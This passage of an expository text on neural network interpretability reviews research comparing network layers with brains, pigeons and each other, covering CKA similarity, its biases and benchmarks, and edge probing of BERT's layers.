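| Colour | 0.3 | 0.5 |
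| Shape | 0.1 | 0.8 |

In the early layer, the object with the same colour as the target is at a distance of 0.1 from it and the object with the same shape is at 0.3, so the colour match is closer. In the late layer, the distances are 0.8 and 0.5, so the shape match is closer. The absolute effect of colour has still grown, from 0.3 to 0.5, but triplets don't show this because they measure only the strength of one feature relative to another.

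Guest and Love measured absolute strength using 81 Gabor patches, which are small patches of blurred stripes. The patches differed in orientation and in spatial frequency, or how close together the stripes are. Neurons in the earliest areas of the visual cortex respond to both features, so according to the textbook account, a network would represent these features in its early layers.

The first test used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activation vectors varies most. In every layer, one of the two main directions correlated with orientation and the other with frequency. All the correlations were higher than shuffled labels would produce (p < 0.001). The network therefore still represents these simple features in its later layers.

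In the second test, Guest and Love showed each patch on the left of the image and ranked all 81 patches, shown on the right, by their similarity to it. If a layer represents orientation and frequency precisely, the same patch should rank first. Its average rank improved through the network and was best in the later layers.

Guest and Love describe the network as an inverted pyramid because each layer represents a wider range of features than the one before. Simple features appear in early layers and remain in later ones, which also represent complex features such as shape. Guest and Love also cite brain studies in which later visual areas encode some simple features better than earlier areas do. No layer can add information about the image, so the inverted pyramid describes how strongly each feature affects a layer's pattern of activity.

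The first test supports the claim that simple features persist. The second is weaker evidence that late layers represent them more precisely, because it also requires the layer to ignore position. An early convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so a patch on the right produces nearly the same activations as a patch on the left, but in different units. The Pearson correlation compares the two vectors unit by unit, so it is low even if the layer encodes the orientation of both patches perfectly. Averaging each channel over the image before comparing the vectors, as Alain and Bengio did for their probes, would remove most of this effect. Without such a check, the result shows that later layers' representation of the stripes depends less on position, but not whether it is more precise.

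The inverted pyramid is compatible with the loss of smoothness found in 2017, since a layer can separate lions from tigers and still arrange striped patches by orientation. But the network had no category for striped patches. For the objects it learned to recognise, its last layers may well ignore differences in orientation or colour that don't affect the label.

### Texture and shape

The preference for shape in late layers seems to contradict a well-known result. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) made images whose shape and texture suggest different categories, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly classified these images by shape, while standard networks mostly classified them by texture.

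Guest and Love compared shape with colour, while Geirhos and colleagues compared it with texture. A layer can give shape more weight than colour and still give texture more weight than shape. Their measurements also differ, since Guest and Love compared activation vectors within each layer, while Geirhos and colleagues recorded the network's final answers.

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2020) directly tested whether texture-biased networks lose shape information. Probes trained on the networks' late layers could decode more shape information than the networks' own answers reflected. A texture-biased network still represents shape but gives it little weight in its decision. This is the same distinction between relative and absolute strength as in the inverted pyramid, and another case where the network may not use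 a feature that a probe can decode.

### Matching layers to pigeons and people

Guest and Love also used their model to infer which level of representation an animal relies on. Edward Wasserman's group had trained pigeons to classify heart scans as normal or abnormal. The pigeons could classify new scans correctly, and Love and colleagues compare the birds' performance to a skilled human's.

The original scans are grey, and technicians add colours according to a fixed rule, so the coloured versions contain no new information. Pigeons trained and tested on coloured scans did best, followed by those trained and tested on grey scans. Those trained on coloured scans and tested on grey ones did worst.

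The exemplar model reproduced this order when it used the lowest level of the network, close to the raw pixels. Like the pigeons, it was more likely to classify a scan as abnormal when the heart had more damage. Guest and Love conclude that pigeons could be using very low-level information, though they note that the model does not prove it. Love and colleagues add that the pixels alone are enough to separate the two groups of scans, so the task doesn't require shapes or other abstract features.

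The match is weak evidence about the pigeons. Three conditions have only six possible orders, so a layer that ordered them at random would match the pigeons one time in six, and the network has 26 layers. The model's accuracies at γ = 1 were also close together, between about 50 and 53 per cent. Its advantage for coloured scans comes partly from the Pearson correlation, as with the red and blue squares, so a different similarity measure might have led to a different conclusion about the pigeons.

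A larger study of people, Eberhardt, Cader and Serre's *How Deep is the Feature Analysis underlying Rapid Visual Categorization?* (2016), found the best match in the middle of the network. In the study, 281 people saw photographs for 50 milliseconds each and had half a second to decide whether each one showed an animal. The researchers trained a linear classifier for the same task on single layers of three image networks, then compared its confidence on each photograph with the proportion of people who answered correctly.

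The classifiers' accuracy at detecting animals rose with depth and reached 95.0 per cent in the highest layer of a network called VGG16, compared with 77.4 per cent for people. But their agreement with people about which photographs were difficult peaked in intermediate layers and fell from about 70 per cent of the network's depth onwards. Eberhardt and colleagues suggest that people use features of intermediate complexity when deciding quickly. Giving people up to two seconds raised their accuracy from 74 to 84 per cent on a separate set of photographs but did not shift the agreement towards later layers.

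### Matching layers to visual brain areas

Studies that match layers to brain areas support the idea that a pigeon or a child relies on a certain layer. Visual information reaches the cortex in area V1 and passes through V2 and V4 to regions that respond to whole objects, such as the lateral occipital complex (LOC).

Güçlü and van Gerven (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, used an encoding model, which works in the opposite direction from a probe. It uses regression to predict one voxel's response from the activations in one layer. They fitted a separate regression for each of the eight layers of an image network, using one person's brain responses to 1,750 photographs, and assigned each voxel to the layer that predicted it best. The table gives each area's average layer and the median correlation between predicted and actual responses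 to 120 new photographs.

| Brain area | Average layer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1.8 | 0.51 |
| V2 | 2.3 | 0.46 |
| V4 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| LOC | 4.9 | 0.30 |

The order of the layers matches the order of the brain areas. The 2016 RSA comparison with 118 images also found a correspondence between the two hierarchies. However, the averages don't show how much better the best layer was than its neighbours. At least one layer predicted responses better than chance in only 13 per cent of the 25,915 voxels, all from one person.

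Güçlü and van Gerven also used their models to identify which of the 120 photographs the person was looking at. They were right 98 per cent of the time with V1 and V2, and 55 per cent with V4 and LOC. In most of the errors with V4 and LOC, the chosen photograph had a similar meaning to the correct one. Less reliable recordings may explain some of the difference, but the errors suggest that later areas respond similarly to images with similar content, much as the middle layer of Inception-v3 did to lions and tigers.

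Matching layers to brain areas is difficult because neighbouring layers are similar. In *Synthesizing images to map neural networks to the human brain*, Peng, Norman and colleagues (2025) computed similarity matrices for 12 layers of Inception-v1, an earlier version of the network that Guest and Love used. With ordinary photographs, the matrices of different layers correlated strongly, so a brain area that matched one layer tended to match many.

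Peng and colleagues therefore generated 16 abstract images for which the 12 layers' matrices were almost uncorrelated. They started from visual noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to reduce the squared correlations between the matrices. They then scanned 30 people looking at the images. Nine of the 12 layers matched particular regions of the brain, and these regions overlapped less than they did with photographs (p = 0.0018).

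But the regions didn't follow an obvious order in which early layers matched early visual areas and late layers matched late ones. Peng and colleagues suggest this may be because the network depends on texture and the images lack recognisable objects. They also returned to ordinary photographs and, for each layer, statistically removed everything that the other 11 layers could explain. The expected order then reappeared, although where each layer mapped in the brain varied between sets of photographs. The correspondence between early layers and early brain areas therefore depends on the stimuli as well as on the network and the brain.

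### A network trained on mouse visual cortex

The networks so far were trained to label photographs, and any resemblance to the brain was a by-product. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of mice from the videos the mice were watching. In *Manifolds and Modules* (2025) and *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026), Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues examined whether this network's layers also resemble the mouse's visual system.

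The network begins with an encoder of ten convolutional layers. A recurrent module then combines information over time, and a readout, trained separately for each mouse, produces the predictions. The researchers gave the network moving stripes, lines and dots and recorded 2,000 units at each stage. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier to decode which of 11 types of stimulus the network had received, so chance accuracy was about 9 per cent. This classifier gives each stimulus the most common label among the three other stimuli whose activation vectors are most similar to its own, so it depends on functional smoothness more directly than a linear probe does.

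For the comparison with the mouse, Bertram and colleagues averaged four scores: RSA, two measures based on linear relationships, and dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which compares how activity changes over time. The table gives the results for selected stages.

| Stage | Stimulus type decoded (%) | Match with retina | Match with V1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, layer 1 | 41 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Encoder, layer 2 | 66 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
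| Encoder, layer 5 | 52 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Encoder, layer 8 | 61 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Recurrent module | 73 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Readout | 63 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Output | 67 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

The recurrent module did best in all three columns. It even matched V1 better than the output did, although the output is the part trained to reproduce the activity of the mouse's neurons. The early encoder layers did not resemble the retina, although a simple correspondence between the two hierarchies would predict that they do. Bertram and colleagues suggest that networks of this kind should include recurrence from the early layers onwards, because the retina also processes changes over time.

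Decoding did not improve steadily from layer to layer through the encoder. At the readout, a linear probe identified 88 per cent of the stimuli, while the nearest-neighbour classifier identified 63 per cent. The stimulus types are therefore easy to separate with flat boundaries, even though the most similar activation vectors often belong to different types.

Which stages resembled the brain also depended on which of the four scores was used. In RSA, the recurrent module scored 0.46 with V1 and the output 0.41, while no other stage in the table scored above 0.10. With the retina, no stage scored above 0.05. DSA gave the first encoder layer 0.91 with V1, slightly more than the recurrent module's 0.88. Bertram and colleagues consider the first layer's high score misleading. Repeating stimuli such as moving stripes make a convolutional layer's activity loop, and DSA can wrongly score these loops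 as similar to the time course of activity in the brain.

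## Matching whole layers to one another: Kornblith et al. (2019)

A network's units are hard to match to a brain's neurons, and also to the units of another network with the same design. Training starts from random weights, so two copies of a network can learn a task equally well and still have no matching units. In one copy, unit 12 may respond to vertical edges, while in the other, unit 40 does, or ten units each respond a little. To find out whether the third layers of both copies do the same job, a researcher has to compare whole layers.

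Kornblith et al. (2019) proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) for matching whole layers to one another in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. According to *System identification of neural systems* (2023), the usual form of CKA is equivalent to one version of RSA under certain conditions.

### How CKA works

Let X be a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit. Y is the same table for the other layer, which may have a different number of units. The researcher centres both tables by subtracting each unit's average over the stimuli. Linear CKA, the usual form, is then

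CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The table YᵀX has one entry for every pairing of a unit in Y with a unit in X. Each entry is the sum, over all stimuli, of the product of the two units' activations, so it is far from zero when the units vary together. The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The numerator therefore adds up the squared entries for every pair of units, so units don't have to be matched one to one. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

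The numerator, ‖YᵀX‖², can also be computed from similarities between stimuli. XXᵀ contains the dot product of the activation vectors for every pair of stimuli, which measures their similarity. Multiplying each entry of XXᵀ by the matching entry of YYᵀ and adding up the results gives ‖YᵀX‖². CKA therefore measures how closely the similarities between stimuli in one layer match those in the other.

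Rotating all of a layer's activation vectors together turns each unit into a mixture of the old ones, but it doesn't change the CKA score, because the distances and angles between stimuli stay the same. Reflecting the vectors or reordering the units doesn't change the score either, nor does multiplying every activation in a layer by the same number, such as 10. But stretching one direction more than the others does change it, because CKA gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary more.

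### A layer that contains another layer

In this example, layer A has one unit, and layer B has the same unit and one more. Every unit already averages zero.

| Stimulus | Layer A | Layer B, unit 1 | Layer B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With A as X and B as Y, the products of A with B's first unit add up to 2, and those with B's second unit add up to 0. The numerator is 2² + 0² = 4. For A alone, ‖XᵀX‖ = 2. For B, YᵀY has 2 and 6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √(2² + 6²) = 6.32. The result is

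CKA = 4 / (2 × 6.32) = 0.32.

A linear probe can recover A from B perfectly by copying B's first unit, yet the CKA score is low because the distances between stimuli differ. Stimuli 1 and 3 are the furthest apart in A but the closest pair in B, where the second unit separates both of them from stimulus 2. A probe can succeed if the information is anywhere in the layer, but CKA also depends on everything else the layer represents.

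CKA can also be high when decodability is poor. If B's second unit were a tenth as active (0.1, −0.2 and 0.1), CKA would rise above 0.999. A linear probe could still read that unit's values from B but not from A.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) instead defines similarity through decoding. Two layers are similar if a chosen type of decoder can reconstruct each from the other, and the score is the lower of the two results. The score therefore depends on the decoder. In the original example, a linear decoder recovers all of A from B but only a quarter of B's variance from A, so the score is 0.25. A decoder that can square its input recovers B completely, since B's second unit equals 3a² − 2, where a is the value in A. This raises the score to 1.

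### Finding the corresponding layer

Several measures of similarity between layers existed in 2019, and Kornblith and colleagues needed a way to choose between them. They trained ten convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The networks differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another. With a good measure, that should be the layer at the same depth.

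The main alternative was canonical correlation analysis (CCA). It finds a weighted sum of the units in each layer such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. SVCCA discards directions with little variance before applying CCA, and PWCCA gives more weight in the average to the sums that account for more of a layer's activity. Linear regression measures how much of one layer's variance weighted sums of the other layer's units can explain.

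| Measure | Corresponding layer found (%) |
|---|---|
| CCA, average correlation | 1.4 |
| CCA, average squared correlation | 10.6 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 |
| SVCCA, average squared correlation | 15.1 |
| Linear CKA without the denominator | 22.2 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |

Kornblith and colleagues left out the output layer, so each search had nine candidate layers and a random guess would be right about 11 per cent of the time. CCA and PWCCA did no better than that.

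CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear transformation of a layer, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. There is a good argument for this, since the next layer's weights can undo any such transformation and leave the network's output unchanged. But Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure with this property gives the same score to all layers that have at least as many units as there are stimuli, provided that the activation vectors are linearly independent. They also point out that such a measure discards the scale of each direction, even though scale affects how a network learns, and networks with different starting weights develop similar directions of high variance.

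The layers' widths probably explain part of the result too. The first layer in these networks has 16 channels of 32 by 32 positions, or 16,384 units, while the last layer before the output has only 64. A wide layer gives CCA and regression many more ways to fit another layer, so the wide layer can seem to match layers at the wrong depth.

CKA's advantage was much smaller in transformers, whose layers all have the same width. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten translation networks with 12 sublayers each, recording activations at four points in every sublayer. Depending on the point, linear CKA found the right sublayer 74 to 96 per cent of the time, and CCA with squared correlations found it 88 to 95 per cent of the time. CKA's near-perfect score on convolutional networks doesn't mean it is the best measure for language models.

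The test assumes that layers at the same depth do the same job. This is plausible for small networks trained on the same images, but the test can't confirm it.

Kornblith and colleagues also used CKA to find layers that a network didn't need. In a convolutional network with 66 layers, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, and the network was less accurate than one with 18 layers (91.3 against 94.8 per cent). Linear probes supported this conclusion, since their accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through the 66-layer network. Networks trained on different sets of photographs had similar early layers but dissimilar later ones.

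### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

CKA can also compare networks with different designs. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues used it to compare ResNets with vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them with attention, much as a language model processes words. Calculating CKA for layers this large takes a lot of memory, so they averaged its components over small batches of images, a method from *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020).

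The ResNets' layers formed distinct stages, with little similarity between early and late ones. In the vision transformers, even the lowest and highest layers were quite similar. The lower half of the ResNet's layers matched roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer's, and the upper half matched roughly the next third. The transformer's last third was unlike any part of the ResNet. Layers at the same relative depth in the two networks therefore don't necessarily correspond.

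Raghu and colleagues attribute the difference in the early layers to attention. Unlike small convolutional filters, some of a transformer's attention heads combine distant parts of the image from the first layer onwards. When they compared groups of first-layer heads with the ResNet's early layers, CKA was highest for the heads that drew on nearby patches and fell steadily as the distance increased.

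The similarity between early and late layers comes largely from skip connections, which carry a layer's input forward and add it to the layer's output. Raghu and colleagues trained transformers with the skip connections removed from one block. The layers before that block then had very little similarity to the layers after it, and performance fell by 4 per cent when the block was in the middle of the model.

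This intervention is stronger evidence than the similarity scores alone, but it also shows why a high CKA score between two layers doesn't mean that the layers between them do little. If each layer makes a small addition to a large vector, neighbouring layers will have very high CKA scores, even if the addition is essential to the answer.

### Moving a few points

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, examined what happens when two layers are identical except that some of the activation vectors in one of them have moved. They proved that as the distance of the move grows without limit, linear CKA between the two versions approaches

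(ρ / (1 − ρ)) × (‖m‖² / V) × √D.

Here ρ is the proportion of stimuli in one of the two groups, either those that moved or those that stayed, and m is that group's average activation vector before the move. V is the average squared length of all the original vectors. D estimates how many directions the activity varies along, and equals 1 if all the variance lies in one direction.

Suppose only one of 10,000 vectors moves. If it had a typical length before the move and D is 25, the formula gives (1 / 9,999) × 1 × 5, or 0.0005, so CKA would fall from 1 to almost 0. Davari and colleagues cite a case from real networks in which a few images with dominant activations made large blocks of layers appear similar.

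Moving many points can be just as misleading. Suppose a flat boundary separates cat points from dog points, and one pushes all the dog points further from the cat points. The same linear classifier still works, and the smallest distance from the boundary to either group can stay the same, but CKA falls. The move has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of the push.

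Davari and colleagues also developed a procedure that adjusts a network to raise or lower its CKA scores substantially while its behaviour stays nearly the same. CKA scores alone therefore can't establish that two networks process information differently, and researchers should check whether a few stimuli dominate the score. The result doesn't show that ordinary training produces such extreme cases.

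### Few stimuli and many units

CKA can also be high for layers that have nothing in common. In the three-stimulus example, a one-unit layer with random values would have an average CKA of 0.63 with layer B. This is twice the CKA between layers A and B, even though B contains A.

The problem can persist with hundreds of stimuli if there are enough units. When many units have independent random activations, the vectors for any two stimuli are almost at right angles, so their dot product is small compared with each vector's dot product with itself. The similarity table then has large values on the diagonal and near-zero values elsewhere. Two unrelated sets of random activations both produce this pattern, so CKA gives them a high similarity score.

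Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the score of two random tables, which simplifies to

√[ p₁ / (p₁ + n + 1) × p₂ / (p₂ + n + 1) ],

where n is the number of stimuli and p₁ and p₂ are the numbers of units. In their brain recordings of people viewing 720 images, visual area V1 had 997 voxels on average, and a region in the left hemisphere that responds to faces had 112. Compared with a network layer of 100,000 units, pure noise would score about 0.76 for V1 and 0.37 for the face region. A researcher could mistake this difference in size for evidence that the layer resembles V1.

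The correction leaves out each stimulus's similarity to itself and adjusts the centring accordingly. Debiased CKA ranges from −1 to 1 and averages about 0 for unrelated data. Kornblith and colleagues described it in an updated version of their paper, and Raghu and colleagues used an approximation of it. But Murphy and colleagues note that other researchers continued to publish results from biased CKA.

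Murphy and colleagues tested biased and debiased CKA on two convolutional networks and on fMRI and magnetic recordings. As a control, they shuffled the brain responses so that the responses no longer matched the images. Biased CKA was only slightly higher for the unshuffled fMRI data than for the shuffled data, and for the magnetic recordings it was the same for both. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled data and slightly positive for the unshuffled fMRI data. It also recovered the expected correspondence between visual areas and layers, which biased CKA had obscured.

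Even with the right formula, researchers need enough stimuli to get a stable score. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA scores between image networks were stable with samples of 10,000 photographs. A version of CKA that emphasises the closest pairs of stimuli still varied slightly more than linear CKA, even with 30,000 photographs.

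### Similarity inherited from the input

Two layers can also have similar representations because both preserve patterns already in the stimuli. If two photographs have nearly the same pixels, even a network with random weights will usually give them similar activations, especially in early layers.

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with the first layer of a ResNet. The researchers made two random networks by adding large amounts of noise to a trained network's weights, then compared their first layers using 20 photographs. The CKA between these layers was 0.99, but it was only 0.95 between the first layers of the trained network and a version trained further on similar photographs.

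Their correction first calculates the similarity table K₀ for the raw images. For each layer's similarity table K, it then uses regression to find the number α for which αK₀ comes closest to K, and keeps the remainder:

K_new = K − αK₀.

CKA between the remainders was 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, so the trained pair now scored higher, as expected. But 20 photographs are very few for a layer with thousands of units, so part of the original 0.99 may come from the bias that Murphy and colleagues describe.

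A larger test also supports the correction. Cui and colleagues trained 50 ResNets on CIFAR-10, compared each with a ResNet trained on a different set of photographs, and checked whether each pair scored significantly higher than random networks did. In the fourth of eight blocks, all 50 pairs passed this test with the corrected measure. With ordinary CKA, none passed when the random networks were made by adding noise, and 28 per cent passed when they were made by shuffling weights. From the fifth block onwards, no more than 4 per cent passed with either version.

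The corrected score measures how alike two layers are beyond what a simple copy of the input would explain. If two networks have both learned to keep colour information from the image, the regression may remove this real similarity. An untrained network, like the one Chrupała and Alishahi used for bracketed sums, provides a comparison without removing anything.

### Benchmarks of similarity measures

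Researchers have proposed dozens of similarity measures, often introducing each one with a new test that favours it. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 of these measures on the same six tests, using 14 network designs for images, language and graphs (data about connected items, such as papers that cite one another).

One test checks whether networks with more similar layers also have more similar accuracy, and another checks whether they make more similar predictions. Three others check whether a measure can separate groups of networks that were trained differently: on correct or random labels, with or without a shortcut in the data that reveals the label, and with different amounts of variation added to the inputs. The last test checks whether similarity falls as two layers of a network get farther apart. The table gives results for BERT on film reviews and ResNet-18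 on photographs. A score of 1 is perfect in every test.

| Test | CKA, BERT | RSA, BERT | CKA, ResNet-18 | RSA, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.06 | −0.23 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Predictions | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Added variation | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

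Both measures tracked the distance between layers well, which supports using them to compare layers within a network. They were much worse at predicting how much two networks differ in accuracy. They were also poor at distinguishing BERT networks that had learned different shortcuts. All the benchmark's tests except the one on layer distance used only the last hidden layer, so their results may not apply to earlier layers.

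No measure was best overall. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. The best measure for images was Jaccard similarity, which checks whether each stimulus has the same nearest neighbours in both layers. Klabunde and colleagues recommend choosing a measure to suit the task.

The ranking also depends on what a benchmark tests. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) tested how well similarity scores separate families of models. It used d′, the gap between the average scores within and between families, measured in standard deviations. RSA did best with 3.95, and linear regression did much worse with 2.02. RSA had not stood out in the 2024 benchmark, since a measure can be good at recognising a network's family without being good at predicting its answers.

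Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, extended CKA by turning each similarity table into a random walk, in which a step from one stimulus to another is more likely when the layer represents them similarly. Taking several steps before comparing two layers brings out broader groups of stimuli. The method can also combine several layers into one table that represents the whole network, by taking each step in a different layer. Khandait and Gerken report the best results so far on the 2024 benchmark's accuracy and prediction tests for both language and images. But because the combined table merges the layers, it can't show which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another.

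Researchers also use similarity scores in debating the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that different networks, as they improve, come to represent the world in the same way. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that a rise in one score does not show that layers are becoming alike in every respect. For example, two networks may increasingly agree on which stimuli are nearest neighbours while the distances between those stimuli remain different.

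## Grammar and meaning across the layers of BERT: Tenney et al. (2019)

CKA measures how alike two layers are, but it doesn't show what either layer represents. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used probes to find which layers of a language model represent grammar and which represent meaning.

BERT is a transformer that Google released in 2018. Its developers hid some words in English texts and trained it to fill them in from the words on both sides. BERT-base has 12 layers and BERT-large has 24. "Layer 0" refers to each word's vector before the first layer. This vector is the same wherever the word occurs.

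The classical pipeline in the title is an older design for language software, in which separate programs run in sequence and each can use the output of the earlier ones. One program labels each word as a noun, a verb or another part of speech, and a parser then works out the grammatical structure. Later programs classify names, determine who did what to whom, and link pronouns to what they refer to. Tenney and colleagues concluded that BERT represents these steps in roughly the same order, from its lower layers to its higher ones.

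### Edge probing

The probes came from an earlier paper. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) called this method edge probing. An edge probe receives the activation vectors for one or two spans of a sentence, where a span is one or more consecutive words. It then labels the span or the relation between the two spans. The table gives an example of each of the eight tasks.

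| Task | Spans | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | "brand" in "it is a global brand" | noun |
| Constituents (phrases) | "is a global brand" in the same sentence | verb phrase |
| Dependencies (grammatical relations) | "atmosphere" and "fun" in "atmosphere is always fun" | subject |
| Entities | "Disney" | organisation |
| Semantic roles | "pushed" and "Mary" in "Mary pushed John" | agent |
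| Coreference | "Obama" and "the former president" | same person |
| Semantic proto-roles | "endorsed" and "it" in "it endorsed the White House strategy" | aware, exists afterwards |
| Relations | "burst" and "pressure" in a sentence about a burst caused by pressure | cause and effect |

Semantic proto-roles describe a participant by several properties instead of a single role, so more than one label can be correct.

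The probe receives only the vectors inside the spans. At layer 0, the vectors for "pushed" and "Mary" are identical in "Mary pushed John" and "John pushed Mary". The probe can tell the two sentences apart only if the network has already mixed information from the rest of the sentence into these vectors.

Within each span, the probe takes a weighted average of the vectors. It joins the averages for the two spans and passes them through a small network with one hidden layer, which gives each possible label a probability. Tenney, Xia and colleagues scored the result by F1:

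F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where the precision P is the proportion of the probe's labels that are correct, and the recall R is the proportion of the correct labels that the probe finds.

These tasks are easier than the ones a real pipeline performs, because the edge probe receives the correct span. A parser has to find the phrase "is a global brand" before it can label it a verb phrase. A high F1 therefore doesn't show that a probe could find where phrases begin and end. Because the probe has a hidden layer, it can also learn more of the task by itself than a linear probe could, a problem that control tasks address.

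Tenney, Xia and colleagues compared probes on BERT and three other models with probes on fixed word vectors. Context helped a great deal on grammatical tasks but comparatively little on semantic ones. BERT's probes also scored 1 to 3 points higher on average when they could use all layers instead of only the word vectors and the top layer. This suggested that the most useful information was in the middle of the network, but it did not show which features were in which layers.

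### Centre of gravity and expected layer

Tenney, Das and Pavlick used two measures to assign a feature to a depth in BERT. For the centre of gravity, they let the probe learn how much to draw on each layer. Its input for a word is

h = γ (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s_L h_L),

where h_ℓ is the word's activation vector at layer ℓ and L is the number of layers. The weights s_ℓ are positive and add up to 1, and γ scales the whole sum. BERT itself stays frozen, while training adjusts γ, the weights and the rest of the probe together. The centre of gravity is the average layer according to these weights:

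centre of gravity = 0 × s₀ + 1 × s₁ + 2 × s₂ + … + L × s_L.

For the expected layer, they trained a series of probes. One could use only layer 0, the next could use layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the whole network. The gain Δ_ℓ is the increase in F1 when layer ℓ becomes available, and

expected layer = (1 × Δ₁ + 2 × Δ₂ + … + L × Δ_L) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_L).

This is roughly the layer at which the probe first labels an example correctly. It leaves out examples the probe can label from word vectors alone and those it can't label even with all the layers.

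The table shows both calculations for a hypothetical network with four layers.

| Layer | F1 with layers up to this one | Gain | Layer × gain | Weight | Layer × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | – | – | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 88 | 8 | 8 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 92 | 4 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 93 | 1 | 3 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 93 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 13 | 19 | 1.00 | 2.70 |

The expected layer is 19 / 13 = 1.46, and the centre of gravity is 2.7. They differ because the expected layer is based on gains, which measure only what each layer adds to the layers below it. All the easy examples count towards layer 1's gain, since it is the first layer that solves them. But layer 3 may represent the feature more clearly for both easy and hard examples, so a probe that can use every layer gives layer 3 the largest weight. Even layer 4, which adds nothing to the score, has a quarter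 of the weight.

The same gap appears in BERT-large, where the gains for many tasks are largest in layers 1 to 7 but the weights concentrate in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to simple statistics about nearby words, which are enough to guess many labels. The largest weights tend to fall on or just after the last layers that still improve the score.

Both averages also hide how widely a feature spreads over the network. In a network with 24 layers, equal weights on every layer give a centre of gravity of 12, and equal gains give an expected layer of 12.5. A feature concentrated in layer 12 would have almost the same values. Tenney and colleagues therefore also calculated how far the weights are from equal, using

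K = s₀ log₂((L + 1) s₀) + … + s_L log₂((L + 1) s_L).

K is 0 when all the weights are equal and log₂(L + 1) when one layer has all the weight. In the four-layer example, K is 0.28 out of a possible 2.32, so the weights favour layer 3 only mildly.

The expected layer has another weakness: adding a layer can lower the score if the probe overfits to irrelevant details. This happened mostly in BERT's last one or two layers. If layer 4 in the example reduced F1 from 93 to 92, its gain would be −1 and the expected layer would fall to 15 / 12 = 1.25, even though layers 1 to 3 had not changed.

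### The order in BERT

In BERT-large, the probes for parts of speech relied on the lowest layers, and those for constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference relied on progressively higher ones. The order was generally the same in BERT-base, and each task appeared at about the same relative depth.

In the texts that Tenney and colleagues used to study single sentences, 89 per cent of the part-of-speech labels were already correct at layer 0, because most words have one usual part of speech. Only the remaining 11 per cent are evidence of how BERT uses context, so the part-of-speech result concerns a minority of words.

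Entities fit the order less well. The probe labelled many names correctly from layer 1, but its score kept improving up to the higher layers. Tenney and colleagues suggest that the late gains come from finer distinctions, such as whether a name refers to an organisation or to a place with a government.

Information about grammar was mostly concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was generally spread across the whole network. For relations and semantic proto-roles, the weights were close to equal and the scores rose gradually through nearly all the layers. Tenney and colleagues leave open whether BERT represents these features poorly or whether meaning is inherently harder to localise. Either way, the results don't support assigning these two features to a particular layer.

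### Toronto and China Today

The order is an average over many sentences, and single sentences can differ. Tenney and colleagues followed the probes' predictions from layer to layer in BERT-base. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", "smoked" is slang for "beat" and "toronto" is a baseball team. The entity probe labelled "toronto" as a place at the lower layers and correctly labelled it as an organisation at higher layers.

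Tenney and colleagues give the layer numbers on a conference poster. By layer 2 or 3, the role probe had identified "toronto" as the thing being smoked, and the entity label changed between layers 3 and 7. A classical pipeline works in the opposite order, classifying names before it assigns roles.

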